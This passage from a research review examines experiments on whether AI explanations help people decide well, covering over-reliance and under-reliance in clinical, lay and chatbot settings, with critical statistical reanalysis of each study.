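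People's decisions are also a poor measure of how well they understand an AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an explanation can change people's accuracy by changing how much they trust or rely on the AI, even if they understand it no better. An experiment meant to show that explanations improve both understanding and decisions has to measure both.

### Whether clinicians do better

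Crowd workers may have little reason to think hard. Participants in Bansal's study spent about 17 seconds on each review and lost five cents if they accepted bad advice. A doctor, by contrast, has years of training and a patient who may suffer from a mistake. The difficulty of the task may matter too. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when people had to solve hard mazes.

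Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital clinicians in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to HealthDay News (2023), the clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two patients without AI, to measure their unaided accuracy. For six others, they saw predictions from either a standard AI model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased.

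The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to MDedge, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were images marking the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. The table adds the reported changes in accuracy to the starting figure of 73.0%.

| What clinicians saw | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
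|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. Neither professional training nor the explanations protected them from a bad model, even though the explanations made the fault visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of images that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. A clinician who noticed this had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

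However, the study does not show that explanations made clinicians accept more wrong advice. They were about two points more accurate with the biased model when they saw explanations, so if anything the explanations helped slightly. The result is closer to what Chu and colleagues found with faulty heat maps of faces, which neither reliably increased people's use of a model nor protected them from its errors. In both studies, the explanation showed which parts of the image the model used, but people still had to work out what that meant for the prediction.

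The study also answers only part of the objection. Its participants had expertise, but they were answering a survey about written cases, and no patient depended on their answers. A clinician at a bedside might be more careful, or might have less time to look at the image.

Other medical studies suggest that an explanation often adds little to the AI's answer. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans each and were 82.5% accurate on their own. Their accuracy rose to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight (15.7% of those covered) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

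Some medical experiments can't detect over-reliance because the AI never makes a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but the researchers used only cases where the advice was correct, so a display that encouraged blind agreement would also have improved accuracy.

### What people learn from incorrect explanations

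An AI can also give a correct answer with an incorrect explanation. Someone who follows it will decide correctly but may learn something false, and the harm may appear only when they do the task alone. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian.

Participants first read a short description of each style and classified six photographs alone. They then classified 12 more with one of four levels of support: none, the AI's answer, the answer with a correct explanation, or the answer with an incorrect one. Finally, they classified another six alone. Each of the four groups had 40 people. The language model GPT-4o supplied the answers, which were always right, and the explanations. The incorrect explanations justified the right style with features of the other styles. The researchers left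 out any claim that participants could disprove just by looking at the photograph, although participants could reopen the style descriptions while they had support.

| Support | Alone, before | With support | Alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% |

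While people had AI support, incorrect explanations made them less accurate than correct ones did (p = 0.021). The AI's advice was always correct, so every mistake in these groups was under-reliance. People rejected the advice 14% of the time when the explanation was incorrect and 7.5% of the time when it was correct. Some may have noticed that the explanation did not fit the answer and wrongly rejected the answer too.

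The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than Spitzer and colleagues imply when they write in their paper's summary that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task alone. After the explanations, people who had seen incorrect ones scored 9.2 points lower than people who had seen correct ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Most of the gap existed before anyone had seen an explanation, since the same group was already 6.7 points behind on the first test. People with incorrect explanations improved by 11.2 points and people with correct ones by 13.7, a difference that could easily be chance.

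Spitzer and colleagues also point to the drop in scores after the AI was removed, which was largest in the groups that had used it, including the group given incorrect explanations. But the AI's perfect advice had raised those groups' scores, so some drop was inevitable without it. The drop doesn't show that people had forgotten anything or learned anything false.

A written test at the end gives better evidence of harm. Participants described and explained each style, and a language model marked their answers against the correct descriptions. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored an average of 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). The scores were 60.0% after correct explanations and 57.2% with no support, and neither differed reliably from the score after incorrect explanations. Incorrect explanations may therefore have confused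 people's ideas about the styles without clearly affecting their ability to recognise a building. Even correct explanations did not produce better descriptions than the AI's answers alone.

The later paper *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* repeats the stronger claim, citing the experiment as finding that incorrect explanations impaired people's independent performance. It also describes an earlier study in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate at classifying birds with an AI's help, particularly if they lacked expertise. That study concerned decisions made with the AI, and Spitzer's evidence is also stronger for those than for independent performance.

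Correct explanations may not teach people much either. In an image-classification experiment, *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found that explanations considerably improved people's performance while they worked with the AI but did not notably improve their long-term learning. The explanations also made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, even when those were wrong. People who perform well with an explanation may therefore be benefiting mostly from the AI's answer, and may lose that benefit when the AI is unavailable.

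### Pooled results and two experiments from 2026

According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which pooled the results of many studies, found that an AI's help improved people's performance but that explanations added nothing to the effect of its predictions. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

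Vaccaro's comparison covers people working with AI, whether or not the AI explains itself, so explanations did not necessarily cause a poor result. Schemmer's analysis directly concerns explanations, but an average effect of zero may hide opposite effects on right and wrong advice, as it did with Bansal's beer reviews. It also predates most research on explanations by current language models, which may affect people differently.

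Two experiments from 2026 separate the effects more clearly. In the visual puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and the explanation that followed raised only people's confidence. The effect of explanations on accuracy did not depend detectably on whether the AI was right, but with just 27 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference. People had also committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation, which may have made them less willing to change it.

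The odds that a person would switch to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale. An explanation that makes someone more confident in a wrong answer could therefore also do harm in similar cases if that confidence carries over, but the experiment did not test this.

Cohen and colleagues followed it by comparing 100 people in five groups, using an AI that was right on six of ten puzzles. People got 24.6% right alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI, depending on what they saw alongside its answer. The differences between the kinds of support were not significant. The group that saw the AI's probability for each possible answer had the highest average, which fits Bansal's finding that a confidence figure is hard to improve on.

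In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars from photographs and technical details, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers selected the cars so that the advice was right on 12 and wrong on four. Half the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice.

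Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which was not a reliable difference. Their overall accuracy rose by 2.9 points, which was significant on the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025).

These figures don't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, which would require a wider gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice. Without explanations, people followed 69.9% of right advice and 60.0% of wrong advice (they overrode the other 40.0%), a gap of 9.9 points. With explanations, they followed 74.6% and 62.3%, a gap of 12.3 points. The 2.4-point increase could easily be due to chance, since the test for a different effect on right and wrong advice gave a p-value of about 0.4. People may simply have agreed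 with the AI a little more often whatever it advised. But each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the data don't rule out a small improvement in telling the two apart.

Agreeing more often was enough to raise the score because the AI's advice was right for three-quarters of the cars. The score rose by 4.7 points on those cars and fell by 2.3 points on the rest, for an overall rise of 2.9 points. Participants had a lot to gain from agreeing more because they had been overriding right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. Even those who saw the most information reached only 66.9% accuracy, whereas copying the AI would have given them 75%.

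Mishra and colleagues also tested another way of showing the AI's reasoning. Along with the overall advice, some participants saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details. This raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but it also led them to accept more wrong advice. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.040).

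The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed. People apparently took agreement as a sign that the advice was right, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, people followed the advice about as often as if they had not seen the conflict, though it might have prompted them to look more closely at the car.

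## What users ask of an AI, and when they doubt or reject its explanations

In the experiments on over-reliance, researchers chose which explanations participants saw. People who use an AI at work or at home have their own questions, which the explanation may not answer. When it doesn't, they have little basis for judging the advice and tend either to accept the explanation on faith or to disregard it. Interviews, think-aloud studies and chatbot records contain examples of both reactions, but few of these sources can show whether the person was right.

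### A bank of users' questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treated an explanation as an answer to a question. They reviewed the explanation methods then available and identified which questions each could answer.

| User's question | Methods that can answer it |
|---|---|
| How does the model work overall? | A ranking of features across all cases, or a rule list or decision tree that imitates the model |
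| Why did it give this output? | Feature attribution, a rule that the case satisfies, or similar cases with the same output |
| Why not a different output? | The features that would change the output if altered, or a nearly identical case with a different output |
| What if this input changed? | A chart of how the output varies with one feature |
| What would have to change to get another output? | The same methods as for "why not", or the same chart as for "what if" |
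| What could change without affecting the output? | A rule that the case satisfies, the same chart, or similar cases |

They added three types of question that call for description, about what data the model learned from, what its output covers and how accurate it is. They then interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM about what users of their AI products wanted to know. About two-thirds of the products described their data or algorithm, but only 37.5% explained individual outputs.

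The interviews produced 170 questions, of which 124 fitted the nine types. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 that applied only to a particular product, such as a request for an article summary. The remaining 24 had no matching method. In these, users asked how the system would change over time, why it used a certain feature at all, what its technical terms meant and how other people had fared with it.

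Some questions that did fit a type still went unanswered. Interviewees often ranked "why" near the top, but said that users mostly asked it after a surprise, when they wanted to know why the AI had not given the output they expected. In a tool for managing stock that one interviewee worked on, LIME could report that a pair of trousers would not sell because it was boot cut, but the user wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. The software often has no record of which alternative the user has in mind, so it cannot make the comparison unless the user can ask for it.

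A designer of an AI tool for doctors thought that explaining its reasoning amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The designer's team instead showed doctors statements from medical papers that matched the patient, because doctors would look up that evidence.

This evidence about unmet needs comes from interviews with designers who spoke for their users and all worked for one company. Nobody measured whether an unanswered question led to a mistake. Designers may also know what users ask for without knowing what would improve their decisions, since the interviewees' views conflict with the experiments in one respect. They ranked questions about accuracy lowest and repeatedly dismissed confidence scores as hard to act on, yet Bansal's participants did as well with a confidence score alone as they did when an explanation was added.

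Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the bank into a procedure in which designers first collect users' questions and then choose methods with the engineers. (Some later interfaces reverse the roles and put questions to the user.)

In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) observed twelve art historians using an AI image tool to search museum collections for their own research. Each searched for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. The researchers did not prompt them to ask for explanations. When the researchers matched the art historians' remarks to the bank's 49 questions, they had to add 11 more questions.

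Most of the new questions have little to do with how a model reasons. The art historians asked what a button did, whether they could upload their own pictures, which museum an image came from, how many images the tool could recommend, and why it had shown them anything before they searched. They often asked who had made the tool, which the researchers connect with judging its reliability. Other new questions are about the effects of past updates and of settings the user can change, and whether the system learns from the user's behaviour.

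The researchers also had trouble using the question bank. They often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?", so a count of which questions people ask depends partly on who matches the remarks to the questions. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, shortened the list because participants would have needed too much time to read it all. It dropped the question of how the correct answers in the training data were produced, since answering it would have required explaining the concept first.

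### Made-up reasons for song contest predictions

An explanation can fail to persuade even when people find nothing wrong with it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested what they call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have no connection to how an AI reached its answer. They gave 80 people ten songs each that had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contests of 1980 to 1998. Participants saw the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of music and guessed each song's placing. They then saw the predictions of an AI called ABBA-cadabra and could change their answers.

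The researchers set the predictions themselves, without a real AI, and made half of them right. For 40 of the participants, the researchers also picked a random line from each song's lyrics and had ChatGPT write a paragraph presenting that line as the main reason for the prediction.

Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw predictions alone. Spillner and colleagues report this as fewer people following the AI, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time if the explanations had no effect. When the AI contradicted them, people in both groups switched 8% of the time on average. The experiment gives little reason to think that bogus explanations make people less likely to follow the AI. It is better evidence that people seldom change an answer they have already committed to.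 The group with explanations also had more reason to keep its answers, because it happened to get more songs right before seeing any predictions (70%, compared with 63%).

Participants who kept their answers were usually right to do so. If someone had seven of the ten songs right, the researchers' rule made the AI contradict four of their answers, three of which were correct. But participants do not seem to have kept their answers because they noticed flaws in the explanations. Of the 23 who commented on how plausible the explanations were, only two called them implausible. Ten found them plausible, and another five found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information. Nobody remarked that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although participants had been told that the AI had learned only from names, countries and lyrics.

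Median stated trust was slightly higher with the explanations (−0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2) than without them (−0.55), but only 31 people answered those questions. As in Papenmeier's study of tweets, people's stated trust in the AI was a poor guide to whether they followed it.

### Intuition as grounds for overriding an AI

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while using an AI, to learn how people reason when they overrule one. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and later saw them again with an AI that was right on ten. For eight cases they saw LIME's scores, and for the other eight they saw two similar cases from the training data, each shown with the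 AI's prediction and the true answer.

People decided no better with LIME's scores than without help, and the scores led them to accept more wrong predictions. With the similar cases, people accepted fewer wrong predictions and did better than either they or the AI did alone. Copying the true answer from the most similar case could not explain this, because that answer was right for the new case only 60% to 63% of the time. However, the analysis was exploratory and the group was small. The researchers had also included extra cases that the AI got wrong, which lowered its accuracy to 62.5% and made it easier to beat.

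Chen and colleagues describe three grounds on which people overrode the AI. The first was a strong opinion about the answer. A participant who believed that truck drivers earn well saw a prediction that contradicted this and said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." The second was knowledge about particular features. When the AI labelled someone a professor, one participant noticed that it had picked up the word "university" but missed "adjunct", and took this as a sign that the prediction was wrong. The third was a suspicion that the AI was unreliable for this kind of case, based for example on seeing it fail on a similar one.

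People without a strong opinion often had no such grounds. One participant studied LIME's scores for a long time, found nothing unbelievable in them and followed the AI because they were unfamiliar with the occupation. Another at first doubted the label "professor" for someone in medicine, then saw the highlighted medical words and decided the person could be a medical professor.

The highlights may also have kept people from forming their own opinion. One participant described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography, and another complained that the highlighting made them "think less". The similar cases were easier to ignore until people had made up their minds. This difference may help explain why Buçinca's participants caught more errors with photographs of similar meals than with lists of ingredients.

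Most of these participants used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts, and thinking aloud may have made them more attentive, as it seemed to in Buçinca's smaller study. People's intuitions can also rest on false beliefs. The participant who ignored the AI about the truck driver would have been just as confident if they had been wrong about what truck drivers earn.

### Professionals who reject correct advice

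Professionals know more about the subject, so they can find fault with an explanation in more ways. They can have good reason to doubt a correct prediction, for example when its explanation cites something irrelevant. Rejecting that prediction would still count as under-reliance, so judging whether the doubt was warranted requires knowing the person's reasons as well as whether the prediction was correct.

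*Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* describes a test in which dementia experts diagnosed five people from their records, then judged a model's predictions and the reasons given for them. All five predictions were correct. In 71% of their answers, the experts accepted both the prediction and the reasons. In 14% they accepted the prediction but thought the reasons were wrong, and in 15% they rejected the prediction.

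The rejections were under-reliance by definition, but the reasons may not have caused them. The experts had already given their own diagnoses, 12 of which were wrong and 43 right, so some may have rejected a prediction because it contradicted theirs. In some answers, experts accepted a prediction but rejected its reasons, so a conflict with expert knowledge does not always lead them to reject the prediction. There were 55 answers in all, so each of these percentages represents only about eight answers.

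*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found a similar conflict. Explanations that listed the variables behind an AI's advice did not significantly increase how closely clinicians followed it, and several clinicians commented that the variables did not seem physiologically plausible. This is a difficult problem for designers, because one reason to use AI in medicine is that it may find patterns doctors don't know about, and a faithful explanation of such a pattern could look wrong to the doctors best qualified to judge it.

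Experts also reject correct advice for reasons unrelated to explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors judging recorded videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to accept the AI's advice, possibly because they preferred their own expertise. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

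In a study of ear disease, clinicians who rejected an AI's diagnosis were sometimes right but more often wrong. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's 499 times. They accepted the AI's diagnosis 395 times and were then right in 379 cases. They rejected it 104 times and were right in 33. In some of the 71 cases where they rejected it and were wrong, the AI may have been wrong too, since there were more than two diseases to choose from.

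Professors rejected 34% of the AI diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 16% for senior residents and 20% for junior residents. Professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48. Professors and senior residents were better than junior residents at choosing when to disagree with the AI, but they were still wrong in more than half of their rejections.

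Clinicians sometimes accept only part of an AI's advice. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive care clinicians an AI's treatment recommendations for real patient cases. Explanations generally raised confidence in the AI, but the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation, rejected another and delayed a third. Counting only whether people followed the advice would misrepresent such decisions.

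Like one of Kaur's data scientists, who gave up on SHAP, some clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) ignored predicted outcomes that they could not make sense of. They defended their original thinking instead. The predictions may have been right or wrong, so this could have been either caution or under-reliance.

Experts make more use of explanations that match how they work. The radiologists in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* rarely looked at numerical attributions for a mammogram, but they often consulted a heat map, frequently before looking at the AI's suggestion. A heat map shows where to look, which radiologists already want to know. Even so, their errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups, so answering a question users have may be necessary for an explanation to help, but it isn't enough. The radiologists diagnosed correctly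 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, and incorrectly 72% of the time when it was wrong.

Clinicians may not ask for an explanation if they already agree with the AI. An HIV clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* would open the explanation if the predicted risk seemed too high, but probably not if it matched their own impression of the patient. Earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people examine its reasoning less. This saves time, but clinicians then don't examine the mistakes they share with the AI.

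Not all professionals are sceptical. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported less trust in them on average. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall but more on its correct advice than its incorrect advice.

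### Doubt in real chatbot conversations

Someone who doubts a chatbot can ask what its answer is based on. To find out how often people do this, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people made public, and from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share.

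A language model picked out 368,644 user messages that engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation and sorted them into three groups. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation without offering a different answer, as in "Are you sure?" "Challenging" meant calling the answer wrong or proposing another, even if the user also asked for evidence. "Accepting" meant carrying on without visibly doing either. By this count, users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them.

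One person, who could not see the model's labels, reviewed a sample of 200 messages from each group and agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed, or whether a second reviewer would have agreed, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

The records also don't show what users believed or did elsewhere. Users count as accepting an answer if they looked it up in another window and then carried on, or if they distrusted it but said nothing. Users who gave up and left are missing, because the analysis required a follow-up message. The labels also don't record whether the user was right. Someone who "corrects" a true statement counts as challenging it, so the 28.7% includes both warranted doubt and under-reliance.

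Biswas and Lin then looked for cues in the answers that went with each kind of reply. They used relative risk ratios, which for checking work as follows:

relative risk ratio = (checks ÷ acceptances, with the cue) ÷ (checks ÷ acceptances, without it)

A ratio of 1.5 would mean 50% more checks for every acceptance when the cue is present. The researchers adjusted the ratios for the topic, the length of the answer, its place in the conversation and the model that wrote it. For web addresses, which were rare, they could adjust only for the platform.

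| Cue in the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Appeal to outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |

All six cues were linked to more checking and more challenging. Only uncertainty was reliably linked more to checking than to challenging or the reverse, and its ratio for checking was just 6% higher than its ratio for challenging. The difference was clearer in requests for technical help, where answers that expressed uncertainty drew slightly more checks but fewer challenges. When people were looking for information, refusals were linked much more strongly to challenges (a ratio of 2.93) than to checks (1.83).

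Visible reasoning traces were associated more with challenges in ShareChat and more with checks in WildChat, so they support no general conclusion. The ratios also don't show that a cue caused the reply. For example, a web address may give users something to dispute, but a sceptical user may also have asked for one earlier. Overall, the cues were weak predictors of what a user would do next. Predictions from the cues scored 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while predictions from the topic, request type and place in the conversation scored 0.592.

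Chatbots' answers mentioned outside authority far more often than they included a link. Of the answers that users went on to accept, check or challenge, 31.9% invoked an authority such as research or experts, while 1.33% contained a web address. The 31.9% is probably too high, because a human check of about 20 flagged answers confirmed only 67% of them. Adjusting for that gives about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address. The 1.33% may understate how often users could see sources, since some platforms display them in panels that the saved records leave out. When an answer mentions an "official notice" without linking to it, a user who wants to read the notice must ask again or take the chatbot's word for it.

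Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In conversations with at least five relevant replies, the most sceptical tenth of users checked or challenged about 71% of answers or more. After one check or challenge, another was 25.5 percentage points more likely at the next opportunity. This difference largely disappeared when the researchers compared replies within the same conversation, so most of it reflected a contrast between sceptical and trusting conversations. Highly sceptical conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those about writing. Faulty code fails when people run it, which probably gives them more occasions to object than a weak paragraph would.

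## Attempts to make people check explanations

People may accept a wrong answer after seeing the explanation for it for at least three reasons. They may not think about the explanation, they may feel that checking it is more trouble than it's worth, or the explanation may contain nothing that would let anyone check the answer. Each problem calls for a different remedy, and researchers have tested remedies for all three.

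### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, started from dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions by quick rules of thumb and only occasionally stop to reason. On this view, users form a general opinion of how good an AI is and follow or ignore it on that basis, instead of weighing each explanation. Some hospitals use checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt such habits in doctors. Buçinca and colleagues tried similar interruptions, called cognitive forcing, on people using an AI.

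The 199 participants, all from Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and was right for 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.

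Two simple designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs did not show the suggestion and explanation at first. In one, people had to click a button to see them. In another, people gave their own answer and could revise it after seeing the AI's. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

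The AI's mistakes all came from failing to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so anyone who compared its list of ingredients with the photograph could have caught them.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
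| All meals: found the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: got both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When people chose which ingredient to remove, forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003). The share who followed the AI on both choices fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance. Even with forcing, people found the right ingredient much less often than people who had no AI to mislead them.

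Forcing also failed to improve people's scores over all the meals. The AI was wrong about a quarter of them, so a 19-point gain on those meals would have raised the overall rate of finding the right ingredient by nearly five points on its own, but the rate rose by only one. The averages therefore imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing did about five points worse, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. By this rough calculation, the gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice grew from about 8 points to 19. Forcing seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong, but because the AI was usually right, the good advice they rejected cancelled most of the benefit.

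Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but their evidence is weaker than this claim suggests. On five-point scales, average trust was 3.91 with the simple designs and 3.72 with the forcing designs, and the average rating for wanting to use the system often was 3.78 and 3.62, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people did find the forcing designs more complex. The claim rests mainly on correlations, in which higher trust and liking went with worse performance when the AI was wrong. Those correlations may reflect differences between people more than differences between designs, since someone who trusts an AI a lot will probably both enjoy using it and accept its mistakes. The three forcing designs also did not differ reliably, so the experiment can't show which was best.

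To see who benefited, the researchers also split participants by their need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. Among people high in this trait, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap between people who enjoy mental effort and those who don't.

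That worry depends on which result one looks at. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among the others. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other also does not show that the groups differ. The evidence on dislike is clearer. Only the people who enjoy thinking trusted the forcing designs less (3.56, against 3.89 for the simple ones) and liked them less. With the simple designs, they were also more easily misled, removing the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. The others were no more astute, since they more often picked a different wrong ingredient.

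Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Users would wait much less, but the designer would need a way to predict those cases.

### Making checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that people are simply prone to accept what an AI tells them. Few people would let software send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss. In their view, people decide, not always consciously, whether checking is worth the effort. One way to write the idea is that a person checks if

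*V* × (*p*_check − *p*_follow) > *C*

Here *V* is what a right answer is worth to the person, *p*_check and *p*_follow are the chances of being right after checking and after following the AI without checking, and *C* is the effort of checking. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and checking always reveals the truth. If a right answer pays 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents. If it pays one cent, checking is worth only 0.2 cents, and almost any effort is too much. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it lowers *C* enough to make checking worthwhile.

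To test this, the researchers used mazes because they could control the difficulty. The mazes were grids of 10, 25 or 50 squares a side, and participants had to say which of four exits a path from the start led to. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed in a pilot. Its explanation was a line showing its proposed route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

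In a first experiment with 340 people, half saw only the AI's answer and half also saw the line. In the small mazes, the line made no difference to over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted this because solving a small maze takes about as little effort as checking a route through it. In the largest mazes, the line reduced over-reliance and, according to an unplanned analysis, also raised accuracy. They had predicted a reduction in over-reliance in the medium mazes too, but found no reliable one.

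Another 170 people got the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They followed the AI's mistakes more often than people who saw the line, in both the medium-sized and the largest mazes. In an unplanned analysis, they did no better than people who got no explanation. The directions described the same route as the line, but following them meant looking back and forth between the text and the maze.

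Over-reliance was also lower when people were paid more. In an experiment with 114 people, all working on the largest mazes, each person earned one cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. The line helped in this experiment too.

The researchers then measured how much people valued explanations. They offered 76 participants a choice between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and 50 credits for a maze that also had an explanation. If someone chose the maze with the explanation, the next offer for it fell to 25 credits, and if they refused, it rose to 75. After five choices, the difference between the two offers showed how much pay the person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for the line in middle-sized mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions. Nineteen credits were worth less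 than two cents, but the pattern matched the one for over-reliance.

In a small exploratory test, nobody accepted the AI's wrong answer when the line turned blue after crossing a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, each with three wrong answers to catch, so the true acceptance rate could well be above zero. The design is also hard to imagine outside an experiment, because software that can detect that its route has gone through a wall can also detect that its answer is unsupported, and could look for another route instead of colouring the line.

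Vasconcelos and colleagues use their account to explain why earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. They suggest that in Bansal's study, judging a review was so easy that highlights saved little effort, while the written arguments about law questions were about as hard to evaluate as the questions themselves. The payments fit this explanation, since even perfect checking would have earned less than one extra cent per beer review. In the fat-content experiment, listing a meal's ingredients likewise left users with nearly all the work of estimating the fat. Cognitive forcing also fits the account, because it makes blind acceptance take more effort, as when a 30-second wait removes the time saved by following the AI.

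All of these interpretations were made after the results were known. If one task can be too easy and another explanation too difficult, the account can fit almost any disappointing result unless someone measures the effort beforehand. The middle-sized mazes show how hard it is to guess when checking an explanation becomes worth the effort. Cohen's small study also complicates the interpretation of the law questions, because a language model's explanations did help people correct wrong answers to similar questions. Those explanations may have been easier to check than the ones Bansal used, but nobody compared the effort.

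Mazes also suit explanations unusually well. Each has one right answer that people can recognise without expertise, and some participants enjoyed the puzzles. The lines always showed the AI's route accurately. A doctor looking at a heat map of a chest X-ray cannot trace a similar path from the coloured patches to the diagnosis.

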